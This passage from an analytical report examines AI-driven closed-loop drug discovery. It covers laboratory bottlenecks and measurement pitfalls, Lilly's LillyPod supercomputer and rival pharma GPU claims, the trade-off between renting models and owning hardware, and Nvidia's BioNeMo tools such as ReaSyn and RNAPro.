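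The first round produced 4 molecules that appeared to act on tubulin, a protein in the cell's internal skeleton. The second produced at least 19 that passed further checks. In that round, the 42% of reactions the algorithm ranked highest contained 80% of the successes. Picking reactions at random, the researchers would have needed to run 80% of them to find that many, so the ranking roughly halved the work. This gain is useful but much smaller than one might infer from the increase from 4 to 19.

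### What slows the cycle down

According to Twist Bioscience, the models in Genentech's loop generate designs in milliseconds, predict their properties in seconds and rank them in minutes. Making the DNA then takes two to four business days, and producing and testing the antibodies takes about four weeks. Faster chips would shorten each round by at most a few minutes. Four rounds of four to six weeks each take four to six months.

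Small molecules have a similar problem. Tyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *onepot CORE* that synthesis is the main constraint on early drug discovery because it is slow, costly and hard to automate across different kinds of molecule. They work for a company that sells automated synthesis, but the MIT results support their claim. The robots made only about half of the molecules they attempted in the first round, and they attempted fewer than a third of those the algorithm had chosen.

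Failed syntheses also distort the training data. If the robots can make only simple molecules, the model gets no measurements of complicated ones and its predictions for them stay uncertain. With a high k, the laboratory would then keep trying molecules it cannot make, unless someone removes them from the list.

Nvidia and Lilly want experiments to run around the clock, which would help, but perhaps less than it sounds. The MIT group started no new work at weekends, so running seven days a week instead of five would give it 40% more working days. Reactions would still take just as long, and in Ginkgo's laboratory each plate normally had to sit for 20 hours while the protein formed.

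A laboratory can test more molecules in each round, but chemists must choose all the molecules in a batch before seeing results from any of them. In the example above, the chemists made E because they had seen D's result. With one large batch, they would have had to choose both at the start.

Recent antibody work shows that rounds can be shorter. In *Reasoning in the loop*, Stanton, Solomon and colleagues (2026) report seven rounds across two projects, done jointly by the AI company Anthropic and the biotech company BigHat Biosciences. The rounds covered about 1,010 variants, and results typically came back in 9 to 10 days. BigHat's automated laboratory produces antibody fragments without growing cells, which saves much of the time that Genentech's method needs. At that pace, a team could complete more than 30 rounds a year if it could also analyse the results and design the next batch quickly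 enough.

### When the measurements mislead

More rounds help only if the measurements are good enough to learn from. In the first GPT-5 round, wells containing the same mixture gave results that varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff adjusted the ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. The researchers also tested each mixture in four wells, which meant they could test only a quarter as many mixtures.

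Averaging repeated tests cannot remove batch effects, which are differences that affect a whole round, such as a new delivery of reagents or a change in the instrument. For example, one of Stanton and colleagues' starting antibody fragments yielded 39 micrograms per millilitre in one round and 16 in the next. Its binding strength measured 15.2 nanomolar in BigHat's earlier test and 3.7 during the project (a lower number means tighter binding). The final version measured 0.63. Stanton and colleagues claimed about a sixfold improvement, using the later measurement as the baseline, but the earlier one would make it twenty-fourfold.

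Unless someone checks for such differences, the loop can treat them as properties of the molecules. Suppose every molecule in the second round looks twice as good because the reagents were fresh. The model would then learn to associate whatever those molecules had in common with better binding. Labs usually guard against this by including some of the same molecules in every round, which takes space on the plate but reveals the shift.

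A perfectly repeatable measurement can also measure the wrong property. Stanton and colleagues heated their antibody fragments and recorded two temperatures, one at which the protein supposedly unfolded and one at which it began to clump. For one fragment, the clumping temperature stayed near 40 °C however stable the protein was. For the other, the supposed unfolding temperature was actually the temperature at which the protein fell out of solution. A loop that relied on the instrument's summary figures would have optimised the wrong property, and a better model would not have corrected the error.

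*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes a similar problem with short strands of DNA that bind to proteins. The early rounds favoured strands that fold into a shape called a G-quadruplex. Further tests showed that many of these strands also bound to proteins other than the target. Of the sequences that did this, 97% had the G-quadruplex shape.

Selection makes such errors worse. Among a million candidates, a few will score well because they are good and others because the test overrates them. The harder an algorithm selects for high scores, the more overrated candidates it can pick up. Docking had this problem in the MIT study, where the top-ranked molecule of the first round blocked only 11% of the enzyme's activity when the robots made and tested it.

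Even a sound measurement may not hold under other conditions. GPT-5's cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates used for most of the testing, probably because less oxygen reached it. Another mixture produced almost as much in tubes and more than twice as much in the plates. The researchers also used one of their best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, but could clearly see only six of them on a standard gel. OpenAI acknowledges that it has not yet shown that the results apply more widely.

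The gap between a test in a plate and an effect in a patient is far larger. A loop that optimised only binding to the GLP-1 receptor could have produced danuglipron, the pill that Pfizer abandoned, and it would have met the loop's goal. Lilly can add tests for toxicity and absorption, but these also only approximate what happens in people.

Human trials are too slow to replace laboratory tests in the cycle. The ATTAIN-1 trial of one molecule lasted 72 weeks, long enough for BigHat's laboratory to complete about 50 rounds. Closed loops are therefore likely to help most with finding and improving molecules, and least with deciding whether a target matters in a disease.

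### What scientists still do

NVIDIA and Lilly call their plan a "scientist-in-the-loop" framework, without specifying which decisions people will make. In the published experiments, people still chose what to optimise, set the budget and decided when to stop. Choosing what to optimise is probably the most important of these decisions, because the algorithm will optimise for whatever goal it is given, even a poor one.

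People also kept the laboratories running. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought new ones that GPT-5 had suggested. The MIT group restocked its equipment, repaired a broken instrument and made the most important molecules by hand. Between the two rounds, it checked the results and adjusted the process, which helped the second round go better.

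People have more work left to do when a task is unfamiliar. In the GPT-5 study, only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had serious design errors. One contained only glucose and ribose in each well because of a mistake in converting units. The software check had already rejected many faulty designs, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed. People did not have to inspect every recipe because the task was well defined and there were strict limits on what the robots would accept.

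Questioning the measurements requires more judgement, and AI can now do some of that too. In the BigHat study, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proposed mutations and did much of the analysis, including work on the raw temperature curves. Researchers set the requirements and strategy, reviewed the designs and decided which to test. They wrote down predictions before running later experiments, to guard against explanations invented after the fact. The resulting antibody fragments bound about six and nine times more tightly than the originals. Like Genentech's study, this one compared the new molecules only with the starting ones, so it does not show whether Claude did better than an experienced biophysicist would have.

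"Scientist in the loop" could mean anything in South San Francisco from a chemist approving every molecule to one who only sets the goals and looks at unusual results. Approving every molecule would slow down a laboratory that is supposed to run day and night. But an expert who never looks at the raw data may not notice that a test has stopped measuring what it should.

### Lilly's first closed-loop laboratory

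Lilly has tried to automate this cycle before. In January 2020 it opened the Lilly Life Sciences Studio in San Diego with Strateos, a company whose software lets researchers control laboratory robots over the internet. Eli Lilly (2020) described the studio as the first laboratory of its kind to combine automated biology and chemistry in a closed loop, and promised a faster cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing molecules.

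Muenz reports in *Innovations in Lab Automation* that the laboratory covered 11,500 square feet and that researchers could use it from anywhere in the world. Lilly designed it as part of a $90 million expansion in San Diego that began in 2017. The $90 million also paid for other research space, so the robotic laboratory cost less than that.

In September 2024, Arctoris (2024), a company that runs experiments for drugmakers, announced that it had bought most of Lilly's Life Sciences Studio laboratory and moved it to Oxford. This doubled the size of Arctoris's laboratory. According to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris*, the purchase included five automated biochemistry modules, equipment for screening large numbers of compounds and a module for cell biology.

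Arctoris said the equipment would help it produce more data and finish projects sooner. Lilly's reasons for selling are less clear. Its scientists may have used the robots too little to justify the cost, or paying other companies to run the same experiments may have become cheaper. Arctoris wanted the equipment enough to ship it across the Atlantic, so the sale does not mean the technology failed.

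The new plan puts more emphasis on training models, which have improved greatly since 2020. Lilly will also have Nvidia's engineers on site, whereas in San Diego its partner supplied software for running robots. But the slow parts of the cycle are much the same as in 2020. Lilly gave up most of its first closed-loop laboratory after four years and eight months, slightly less than the five years planned for this one.

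## Lilly's supercomputer and those of other drugmakers

Lilly's supercomputer in Indianapolis is much further along than the laboratory in South San Francisco. Lilly announced the machine in October 2025, assembled it in four months and opened it as LillyPod on 25 February 2026. LillyPod has 1,016 GPUs. *Six months in, Lilly says its supercomputer is starting to change* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Fuchs as recalling that Lilly had about eight GPUs for research when he joined in 2024, and later 100.

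The GPUs are Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra model, also known as the B300, housed in 127 computers with eight GPUs each. Nearly 5,000 connections join them, according to NVIDIA's *Now Live*, a post about the opening, and let many GPUs work on one model at the same time. The GPUs' fast memory totals more than 290 terabytes, about 40% of the 700 terabytes of data that Lilly's genomics team works with.

Eli Lilly said in *Lilly partners with NVIDIA to build the industry's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2025) that the machine would run on 100% renewable electricity and use the site's existing chilled water for cooling. By the opening in February, NVIDIA was saying that Lilly aimed to reach 100% renewable electricity by 2030.

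### Where the 9,000 petaflops come from

LillyPod's rating of more than 9,000 petaflops is the combined maximum of its 127 eight-GPU computers. Buntz gives 72 petaflops for each computer when it trains models with 8-bit numbers, which makes a total of 9,144 petaflops.

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Neural networks work surprisingly well despite such coarse rounding, and chips can process numbers with fewer bits much faster. Developers use 4-bit numbers, which can take 16 values, mostly to run finished models. At that precision, each computer's rating doubles to 144 petaflops and LillyPod's to about 18,300.

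Nvidia's 8-bit rating also applies only when the GPUs can skip half of the multiplications because the model contains zeros in a regular pattern. Most training cannot use this shortcut. Without it, the maximum is about 4,570 petaflops, half the advertised figure.

The Top500, the best-known public ranking of supercomputers, ranks machines by their measured speed on Linpack, a test in which they solve a huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers. These "double-precision" numbers are accurate to about 16 digits, which keeps small rounding errors from building up over the millions of steps in a physics simulation. LillyPod's 9,000 petaflops cannot be compared directly with a Top500 result, because the two figures count different operations and only the Top500 figure comes from a test.

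Buntz (2025) pointed out in *Lilly says it’s building pharma’s most powerful AI supercomputer with Nvidia* that Lilly had not disclosed a Linpack result when it announced the machine. He expected LillyPod to rank among the more powerful commercial systems. It would probably do badly on Linpack, however, because Nvidia left very little double-precision hardware in the B300. Each GPU reaches a little over one teraflop (a thousandth of a petaflop) in double precision, so the whole machine would peak at slightly more than one petaflop.

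Whether LillyPod is faster than BioHive-2, a supercomputer owned by the drug discovery company Recursion, depends on the test. BioHive-2 has 504 of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs and ranked 69th on the Top500 in June 2025. An H100 can do more than 60 teraflops in double precision, so BioHive-2 would easily beat LillyPod on Linpack. But LillyPod's rating with 8-bit numbers is about four and a half times BioHive-2's, and that comparison is much more relevant to training AI models.

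NVIDIA's *Lilly Deploys World’s Largest, Most Powerful AI Factory for Drug Discovery* also mixes the two kinds of arithmetic when it equates one of LillyPod's GPUs with about 7 million of the Cray supercomputers that Lilly used around 1990. Dividing the GPU's nine petaflops by 7 million gives about 1.3 billion operations per second for each Cray, which is close to what such a machine could do in double precision. In double precision, the GPU would equal roughly a thousand Crays.

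### What LillyPod can train

Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a well-run project might achieve 40% of the practical maximum. At 40% of 4,570 petaflops, LillyPod would perform about 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second, or 4.7 × 10^24 in 30 days.

LillyPod has a lot of computing power for biology. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, which LillyPod could do in a week. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest language models of that year. LillyPod would need eight months for that. The developers of today's best language models generally don't disclose how many operations they use, but the number is almost certainly far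 higher. If Lilly trained with 16-bit numbers, as many developers still do, both times would double.

These estimates also assume that one project uses the whole machine. On the day LillyPod opened, Lilly was already using it for genomics, peptide design, single-cell biology, imaging and manufacturing, according to Buntz (2026), in *Eli Lilly’s LillyPod supercomputer goes live with 1,016 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Lilly also uses it to run language models that other companies have trained. With a quarter of the GPUs, a team would need almost four weeks to train a model the size of ESM3.

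The machine therefore suits the models Lilly says it wants to train. They include protein diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a protein structure, and graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms linked by bonds. Lilly could train several large models of this kind each year and repeat failed runs, but it could not realistically compete with the leading AI companies on general language models.

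Other organisations are building much larger supercomputers. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes plans for one US government machine with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs and another with 100,000. A machine that size would be of little use for many of Lilly's problems, which are limited by data rather than computing. For example, LillyPod could process a few thousand measurements of liver toxicity in minutes.

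### Two thousand molecules or billions

Lilly's main argument for the supercomputer is that it frees scientists from the limits of the wet lab. NVIDIA estimates that a highly productive laboratory team works through roughly 2,000 molecular ideas per target per year, because it has to make and test each one. Yue Wang Webster, who leads research informatics at Lilly, said that in the dry lab "you can test billions of molecule ideas at your fingertips".

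Whether LillyPod can screen billions of molecules depends on the model. A fast model might score a molecule in a thousandth of a second, so 1,016 GPUs could score a billion in about 16 minutes. A more detailed model, which predicts how the molecule sits in the protein, might take 20 seconds per molecule, so a billion would take the whole machine more than seven months. Researchers can instead score all the molecules with the fast model, then run the detailed one on only the best million. That second step would take about five and a half hours.

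Antibodies can be even harder to find. Fuchs said Lilly needs "hundreds of GPUs to just find one antibody", according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly debuts Nvidia supercomputer with fanfare and focus on escaping traditional pharma*. If one search takes 300 GPUs, LillyPod can run three at a time.

In 2020 a group led by researchers at Harvard reported that it had already scored more than a billion molecules against a single protein by docking, using ordinary processors. LillyPod's advantage is that it lets Lilly use slower, more accurate models, retrain them on its own data and do this for many targets.

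The larger problem is that Webster used the word "test" for a prediction. Chemists make and measure the 2,000 molecules a year in the laboratory, while a model estimates what measurements of the billions would show. If researchers have checked the model on similar molecules, its scores are good evidence about which ones to make first, but they do not establish that chemists can make a molecule or that it binds to the target, let alone that it would be safe or help patients.

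Even a very accurate model produces many false leads when it screens this many molecules. Suppose 1,000 molecules in a library of a billion work, and the model correctly identifies 90% of them but wrongly accepts one in every thousand of the others. It would pass 900 good molecules and about a million bad ones. If the laboratory picked 2,000 of these at random to make and test, it would find about two that work.

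This would still be an enormous improvement over 2,000 random picks from the whole library, which would have about a 0.2% chance of including even one working molecule. But most of the year's chemistry would go into molecules that fail. Adding nine billion similar molecules to the library would not change the success rate, unless the laboratory also became stricter about which scores it accepted. A model that made a tenth as many false positives would raise the number of working molecules from two to about 18. In this example, better training data would help much more than a larger search.

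NVIDIA overstates the case when it writes that LillyPod "removes this constraint", because the laboratory can still make only about 2,000 molecules per target. Chemists can, however, choose them from a far larger set. Lilly has described one molecule that an AI model on its systems helped to improve, which is a better argument for the machine than the number of molecules it can score. To show how much LillyPod helps, Lilly would need to publish what share of the molecules it made worked before and after the machine opened.

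### What Vera Rubin adds

Less than a year after LillyPod opened, Nvidia was shipping its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. The main version, the NVL72, is a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator that holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 conventional processors called Vera. Fast links connect the chips so that they work together as one large computer. In LillyPod, such links connect only the eight GPUs inside each computer, and a slower network connects the computers to each other.

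The faster links help most with models too large for eight GPUs. Lilly's general language models may be that large, but most biology models are not. The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters, which take up about 98 gigabytes when stored as 8-bit numbers, and a single B300 has nearly three times that much memory. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, but eight GPUs would probably still have enough.

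Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs are also individually faster. Nvidia rates each one at 50 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, compared with 18 for each GPU in LillyPod. Nvidia also says that Vera Rubin can generate ten times as many tokens as Grace Blackwell with the same amount of electricity, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, so this figure applies to running language models. Training a model of small molecules could benefit much less.

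In August, Huang described Vera Rubin in NVIDIA's quarterly results as "now in full production". According to 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, Nvidia reported by mid-November that it was shipping the cabinets and that some were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, which all rent out computing. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the chips' revenue in that quarter at $20 billion.

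On 1 December, the Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said that the company was shipping more than 1,000 cabinets a month, as 박 reports. That is about 72,000 GPUs a month, or as many as LillyPod contains roughly every ten hours. The companies do not appear to have announced a delivery to Lilly or to the joint laboratory, but the laboratory could still be using Vera Rubin by renting it from one of the cloud companies.

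### Who has the most powerful machine

The records that Lilly, Roche and Bristol Myers Squibb have claimed for their Nvidia machines differ in wording:

| Company | GPUs | Arrangement | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilly, October 2025 | 1,016 Blackwell Ultra | One machine in Indianapolis, which Lilly owns and runs | "the most powerful supercomputer owned and operated by a pharmaceutical company" |
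| Roche, March 2026 | 2,176 Blackwell on its premises; more than 3,500 with cloud | Sites in the United States and Europe, plus cloud computing | "the pharmaceutical industry's largest announced hybrid-cloud AI factory" |
| Bristol Myers Squibb, July 2026 | 576 Rubin, still to come at the time | A new system that will work together with an older one | "most powerful and energy-efficient single-owned Nvidia infrastructure in life sciences" |

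Roche has the most GPUs. It claims "the greatest announced GPU footprint available to a pharmaceutical company" (Roche, 2026), which can include GPUs in the cloud, but even without those it has more than twice as many as Lilly. If Roche's GPUs have the same 8-bit rating as LillyPod's, the ones on its premises add up to about 19,600 petaflops. Lilly claims only to have the most powerful single supercomputer, which could still be true because Roche's GPUs are spread over two continents and its release does not give the size of the largest group.

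Bristol Myers Squibb has ordered the fewest GPUs, but they are the newest. Nvidia's *Bristol Myers Squibb Building Life Science Industry’s Most Advanced AI Factory* describes eight Vera Rubin cabinets. At 72 GPUs per cabinet, the machine would have 576 GPUs. Each GPU can reach 50 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, so together they would reach 28,800 petaflops, over 50% more than LillyPod's 18,300. Bristol Myers Squibb will therefore probably have the faster machine once Nvidia delivers it, at least for running language models.

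The term "single-owned", which Fierce Biotech quotes from the company's release, is harder to interpret. It presumably excludes rented computing. But if Roche owns all the GPUs on its premises and they match LillyPod's, together they provide about 39,200 petaflops at 4-bit precision, well above Bristol Myers Squibb's new system. The claim would then be true only if it refers to a single machine, which the company does not say.

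Lilly might keep its title because of the words "and operated". The data-centre company Equinix manages Bristol Myers Squibb's first Nvidia supercomputer, according to NVIDIA's *Computational Science Accelerates Research Innovation at Bristol Myers Squibb*. It is unclear whether Equinix will manage the second.

The baseline for the energy claim is also unclear. NVIDIA credits the new system with up to ten times the performance per megawatt "of the infrastructure it replaces", while Pharmaceutical Executive's *Bristol Myers Squibb Expands Collaboration with Nvidia to Build AI Factory* (2026) compares it with the "prior architecture". The second phrase suggests Blackwell, but Bristol Myers Squibb's existing supercomputer is about three years old, so it must use pre-Blackwell chips. The company also plans to keep that machine and combine it with the new one, so it is not obvious what the new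 one replaces.

In February, Nvidia called LillyPod the world's most powerful "AI factory" for pharmaceutical work, and in July it gave Bristol Myers Squibb much the same title. Jensen (2026), in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*, calls the drugmakers' announcements a "war of superlatives".

The drugmakers seem to have work for the chips. Erin Davis, who runs research technology at Bristol Myers Squibb, told NVIDIA that the company's existing supercomputer was "saturated", partly because its scientists train their own models. But when a senior colleague asked whether she could also fill the new one, she replied, "Just give us time." A drugmaker that buys GPUs before it needs them will find some use for them, but that use may not be a good one.

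### Owning computers or renting models

Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that competes with Lilly in weight-loss drugs, announced a different kind of deal in September 2026, in which it pays to use AI models that Anthropic trains. According to Novo Nordisk's *Novo and Anthropic will collaborate to advance drug discovery with Claude* (2026), it will use the models to write software and will test Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, on particular tasks in drug research. Jensen notes that Novo did not disclose the financial terms.

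Anthropic is only one of Novo Nordisk's suppliers. Novo had already announced a partnership with OpenAI in April, covering research, manufacturing and staff training, and in August it added one with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for work that includes finding drug targets. Lilly will have the same 1,016 GPUs for years, whereas Novo can move work to whichever supplier has the best model at the time.

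Renting also gives Novo access to models it could not get any other way. The strongest language models are not available for download, and Lilly's eight-month training time for a 2024 model suggests that no drugmaker could train a competitive one on a machine like LillyPod. Open-weight models narrow the gap, but they are usually some months behind the strongest models.

Whether it is cheaper to rent or buy GPUs depends on how steadily a company uses them. If buying one GPU and running it for four years costs $70,000, and renting one costs $4 an hour, then owning is cheaper when the GPU is busy for more than half of the roughly 35,000 hours in four years. A company with a few big training runs a year should rent, while one that trains models all year and lets thousands of employees use them at night and at weekends should probably buy. Outsiders don't know what LillyPod cost or how busy it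 is, so they cannot tell whether it was a good purchase.

A company that owns its GPUs can also let people experiment without worrying about the cost of each attempt. Scientists who have to justify each purchase may never try an unusual idea that would have worked. Fuchs said that Lilly's staff can use the language models on LillyPod with no token or budget limits, Buntz reports. Davis similarly promised scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb that no one would have to wait. Both machines still have limited capacity, and a large training run takes GPUs away from everyone else.

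Fuchs also argued for "controlling our own destiny", saying that no private company should decide what AI research drugmakers can do. His concern is reasonable. AI companies restrict some questions about biology because the answers could help someone make a weapon, and their filters can also block legitimate work on toxins or viruses. A supplier can also raise its prices or withdraw a model halfway through a project. Lilly avoids these problems when it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but it still depends on one private company for the chips, the network and the software that manages them.

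Hardware also becomes outdated faster than new drugs can be developed. Diogo Rau, Lilly's chief information and digital officer, said the medicines the company is working on now would show the benefits "in the 2030s at the earliest", according to Buntz. By then LillyPod will be several generations out of date. Lilly will have to keep buying new machines to stay level with its competitors, whereas Novo relies on its suppliers to do that.

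Most of these companies do both. Roche counts more than 1,300 cloud GPUs in its total. Bristol Myers Squibb has an agreement to give its employees Anthropic's Claude, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Bristol Myers Squibb & Anthropic redraw biopharma with Claude-powered enterprise AI*. Novo does not rely entirely on rented models. The trade publication Drug Discovery and Development reports that the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the company, helped set up the Danish supercomputer Gefion. It uses the same Nvidia design as LillyPod.

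Owning computers makes the most sense for Lilly when it trains models on its own experimental data and uses them every day. For general language models, Novo's approach looks better, unless the supplier's restrictions interfere with the research. Buntz asked in February whether owning the hardware would give Lilly a lasting advantage or only an early start. The early start was short, because Roche announced more than twice as many GPUs less than three weeks after LillyPod opened.

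## Nvidia's BioNeMo software and the companies that use it

Nvidia and Lilly plan to build the joint laboratory's models with BioNeMo. According to Nvidia, 18 of the top 20 pharmaceutical companies already use this software. That number is hard to interpret because it could include both a company that trains all its models with Nvidia's code and one where a single chemist has tried a free model.

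### What BioNeMo contains

BioNeMo is really several products under one name:

| Part | What it is for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Predicting structures and designing molecules on the user's own computers | RNAPro, ReaSyn |
| NIM microservices | Running a model without installing all the software it depends on | OpenFold3, Boltz-2, DiffDock |
| Recipes | Training large biology models or adapting existing ones | Example code for protein models |
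| Libraries | Speeding up routine calculations | nvMolKit for chemistry, Parabricks for DNA sequences |
| Skills | Telling AI agents how to use the other parts | Instructions for folding a protein with OpenFold3 |

Nvidia's researchers developed some of the models, often with universities, but several of the best known come from elsewhere. OpenFold3, for example, is an open reimplementation of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. Nvidia mostly makes such models run faster and packages them so that other programs can call them.

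On 12 January 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a "major expansion" of BioNeMo, consisting of RNAPro, ReaSyn v2, the Recipes and nvMolKit. Nvidia had already put ReaSyn v2 online in October 2025 and RNAPro three days before the announcement.

The Recipes are useful to a biology group that has a good idea for a model but nobody who knows how to split it across dozens of GPUs or train it with low-precision numbers without spoiling the results. Each Recipe is a working example of such a training run, which the group can copy and change. Lilly hopes to learn much the same things from Nvidia's engineers in person, so it probably needs the Recipes less than a small biotech company does.

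nvMolKit speeds up calculations that chemists usually do with RDKit, a free toolkit that runs on ordinary processors. It moves some of the heaviest ones onto GPUs, such as measuring how similar molecules are and generating their three-dimensional shapes. These jobs grow quickly with the size of the library. To compare every molecule in a set of one million with every other, a computer has to make about 500 billion comparisons, and a GPU can make thousands of them at once.

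### How ReaSyn plans a synthesis

AI models often design molecules that nobody can make, and many syntheses failed in the MIT experiment too. ReaSyn is meant to reduce this problem by generating each molecule together with a series of chemical reactions for making it.

*Rethinking Molecule Synthesizability with Chain-of-Reaction* (Lee, Kreis and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of ReaSyn. It used 115 types of reaction and 211,220 ingredients from the chemical supplier Enamine's US catalogue of October 2023. Combining these repeatedly could in principle produce more than 10^60 molecules. ReaSyn looks for a route to the molecule that most resembles a given target.

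Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is CCO. ReaSyn is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, and it generates a route as a sequence of such text. Suppose the target has two benzene rings joined together, with a ring called piperidine attached to one end through an amide bond. ReaSyn could build it like this:

1. It generates the text for a first ingredient, 4-bromobenzoic acid. If the text does not exactly match an item in the catalogue, the program substitutes the most similar one.
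2. It generates a second ingredient, piperidine, in the same way.
3. It predicts a reaction type, here an amide coupling, which joins an acid to an amine.
4. Ordinary chemistry software applies the rule for that reaction and works out the product. The program adds this product to the sequence, so the model can use it when predicting the next step.
5. ReaSyn generates a third ingredient, phenylboronic acid, and a reaction that puts its benzene ring where the bromine was. The software works out the final molecule.

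The program extends several partial routes at once and drops those with the lowest scores. When it cannot find a route to the target molecule, it returns a route to a similar one, which may be just as useful to a chemist who only needs the same effect.

The name "chain-of-reaction" alludes to chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning that language models write before an answer. The intermediate products helped less than the name suggests. In a version without the final stage of training, omitting them reduced the success rate from 76.1% to 74.7% on one test but raised it from 40.4% to 43.8% on another.

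Version 2 improves the search. According to NVIDIA's *ReaSyn* (2025), the model card for both versions, the program can also work backwards from the target, as chemists usually do. A second model then edits the whole route by inserting, deleting or replacing parts of it. The program repeats this cycle and keeps the route whose product is closest to the target.

The main benchmark measures how often a model finds a route to exactly the molecule it was given. Each test has 1,000 molecules. The table compares both versions with SynFormer, an earlier model of the same kind. The figures for version 2 come from an online summary of its paper, *Exploring Synthesizable Chemical Space with Iterative Pathway Refinements*.

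| Test molecules | SynFormer | ReaSyn v1 | ReaSyn v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds that Enamine offers to make to order | 63.5% | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| Compounds from ChEMBL, a database of published drug research | 18.2% | 21.9% | 31.7% |
| Compounds made partly from ingredients absent in training | 15.1% | 41.2% | 87.9% |

The differences between the last two columns are large. Small ones would mean little, because SynFormer scored up to three points higher when the researchers reran it for the second paper.

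The ChEMBL result is the most informative for a drugmaker. Chemists have made nearly all of those molecules, yet version 2 found an exact route to fewer than a third. Many of them probably need reactions or ingredients that are not on its lists. The Enamine test is much easier because Enamine designed those compounds to be simple to make from its own stock.

Lee and colleagues also put version 1 of ReaSyn inside a program that evolves molecules towards a desired property. The program averaged 0.638 on a set of standard tasks with ReaSyn and 0.633 without it, and the molecules it found with ReaSyn looked easier to make. Requiring a synthesis route therefore didn't lower the average score, but it did lower the score on a task based on the diabetes drug sitagliptin, from 0.524 to 0.342.

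In another test, the researchers started with ten hits for an enzyme called JNK3 and asked for 100 variants of each. Of the variants from ReaSyn, 11.3% were both close to the original hit and predicted by another model to block the enzyme better, about twice SynFormer's 5.4%. Nobody made the variants or tested them on the enzyme.

Nvidia acknowledges in the model card that ReaSyn ignores reaction conditions and yields, which is a serious limitation. If each step in a three-step route turned only 20% of the material into the desired product, less than 1% would remain, but ReaSyn would not rank that route below one with high yields. In January, Nvidia described the model as "ensuring AI-designed drugs are practical to synthesize", which is too strong. It is better suited to removing hopeless candidates from a long list before chemists look at the rest.

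### How RNAPro predicts the shape of RNA

RNA carries copies of genetic instructions in cells and does many other jobs, some of which depend on the shape it folds into. Some drugs are made of RNA, and others could work by binding to it. Predicting RNA's structure is much harder than predicting a protein's, partly because there are fewer examples to learn from. NVIDIA's model card *RNAPro-Public-Best-500M* (2026) lists 5,135 RNA sequences with known structures in the main training set.

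RNAPro came out of a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,700 teams submitted programs, which the organisers tested on RNA structures that were not yet public. The leading method searched for a known structure that resembled the new RNA and used it as a template. It surprised the organisers because it did not use deep learning.

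After the competition, researchers from Nvidia, Stanford and elsewhere combined this approach with several others in a single model, RNAPro. It starts with related RNA sequences from other organisms. If two positions in these sequences tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded molecule. The model also uses a template, converted into a map of distances between the building blocks, and features from a separate model that learned from chemical experiments on RNA.

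RNAPro uses all this to estimate how each pair of building blocks relates in space, and refines the estimate repeatedly. It then uses diffusion, as some protein models do, to produce a three-dimensional structure. The researchers got five predictions for each RNA by running RNAPro once with each of five templates.

They scored the predictions from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.45 means the overall fold is right. Only the best of the five counted. This makes the scores somewhat flattering, since someone with a new RNA would not know which prediction was best. The average scores were:

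| Method | All 20 RNAs | The 10 also given to human experts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 0.464 | 0.396 |
| Best competition entry | 0.578 | 0.491 |
| Vfold, a team of human experts | not available | 0.507 |
| RNAPro | 0.648 | 0.541 |
| Closest structure already in the public archive | 0.679 | 0.611 |

RNAPro did clearly better than AlphaFold 3 and slightly better than the human experts. However, always copying the closest structure in the archive (last row) would have beaten RNAPro on average. Nobody could use this as a method of prediction, because the researchers found the closest structure by comparing every entry with the correct answer.

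RNAPro can improve on a template. For one small RNA that binds the molecule xanthine, the best template scored 0.704 and RNAPro scored 0.851, mostly because it predicted some irregular loops correctly. But 19 of the 20 RNAs had a usable template in the archive. Researchers most need predictions for RNAs without one, and it is unknown how well the model works on those.

The comparison with the experts also somewhat favored RNAPro. Vfold made its predictions before the structures were public, while the researchers built RNAPro afterwards and compared several versions on the same 20 RNAs. A version they selected using other RNAs scored 0.636 on these 20, which is probably a better guide to RNAPro's accuracy. Lee and colleagues say the model still needs a blind test. They did not test how well it predicts small molecules binding to RNA, which a chemist designing a pill would need to know.

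### Testing Nvidia's claims about its partners

In the January announcement, Nvidia also named dozens of companies that use its software, from model developers to makers of laboratory robots. The descriptions range from modest to ambitious.

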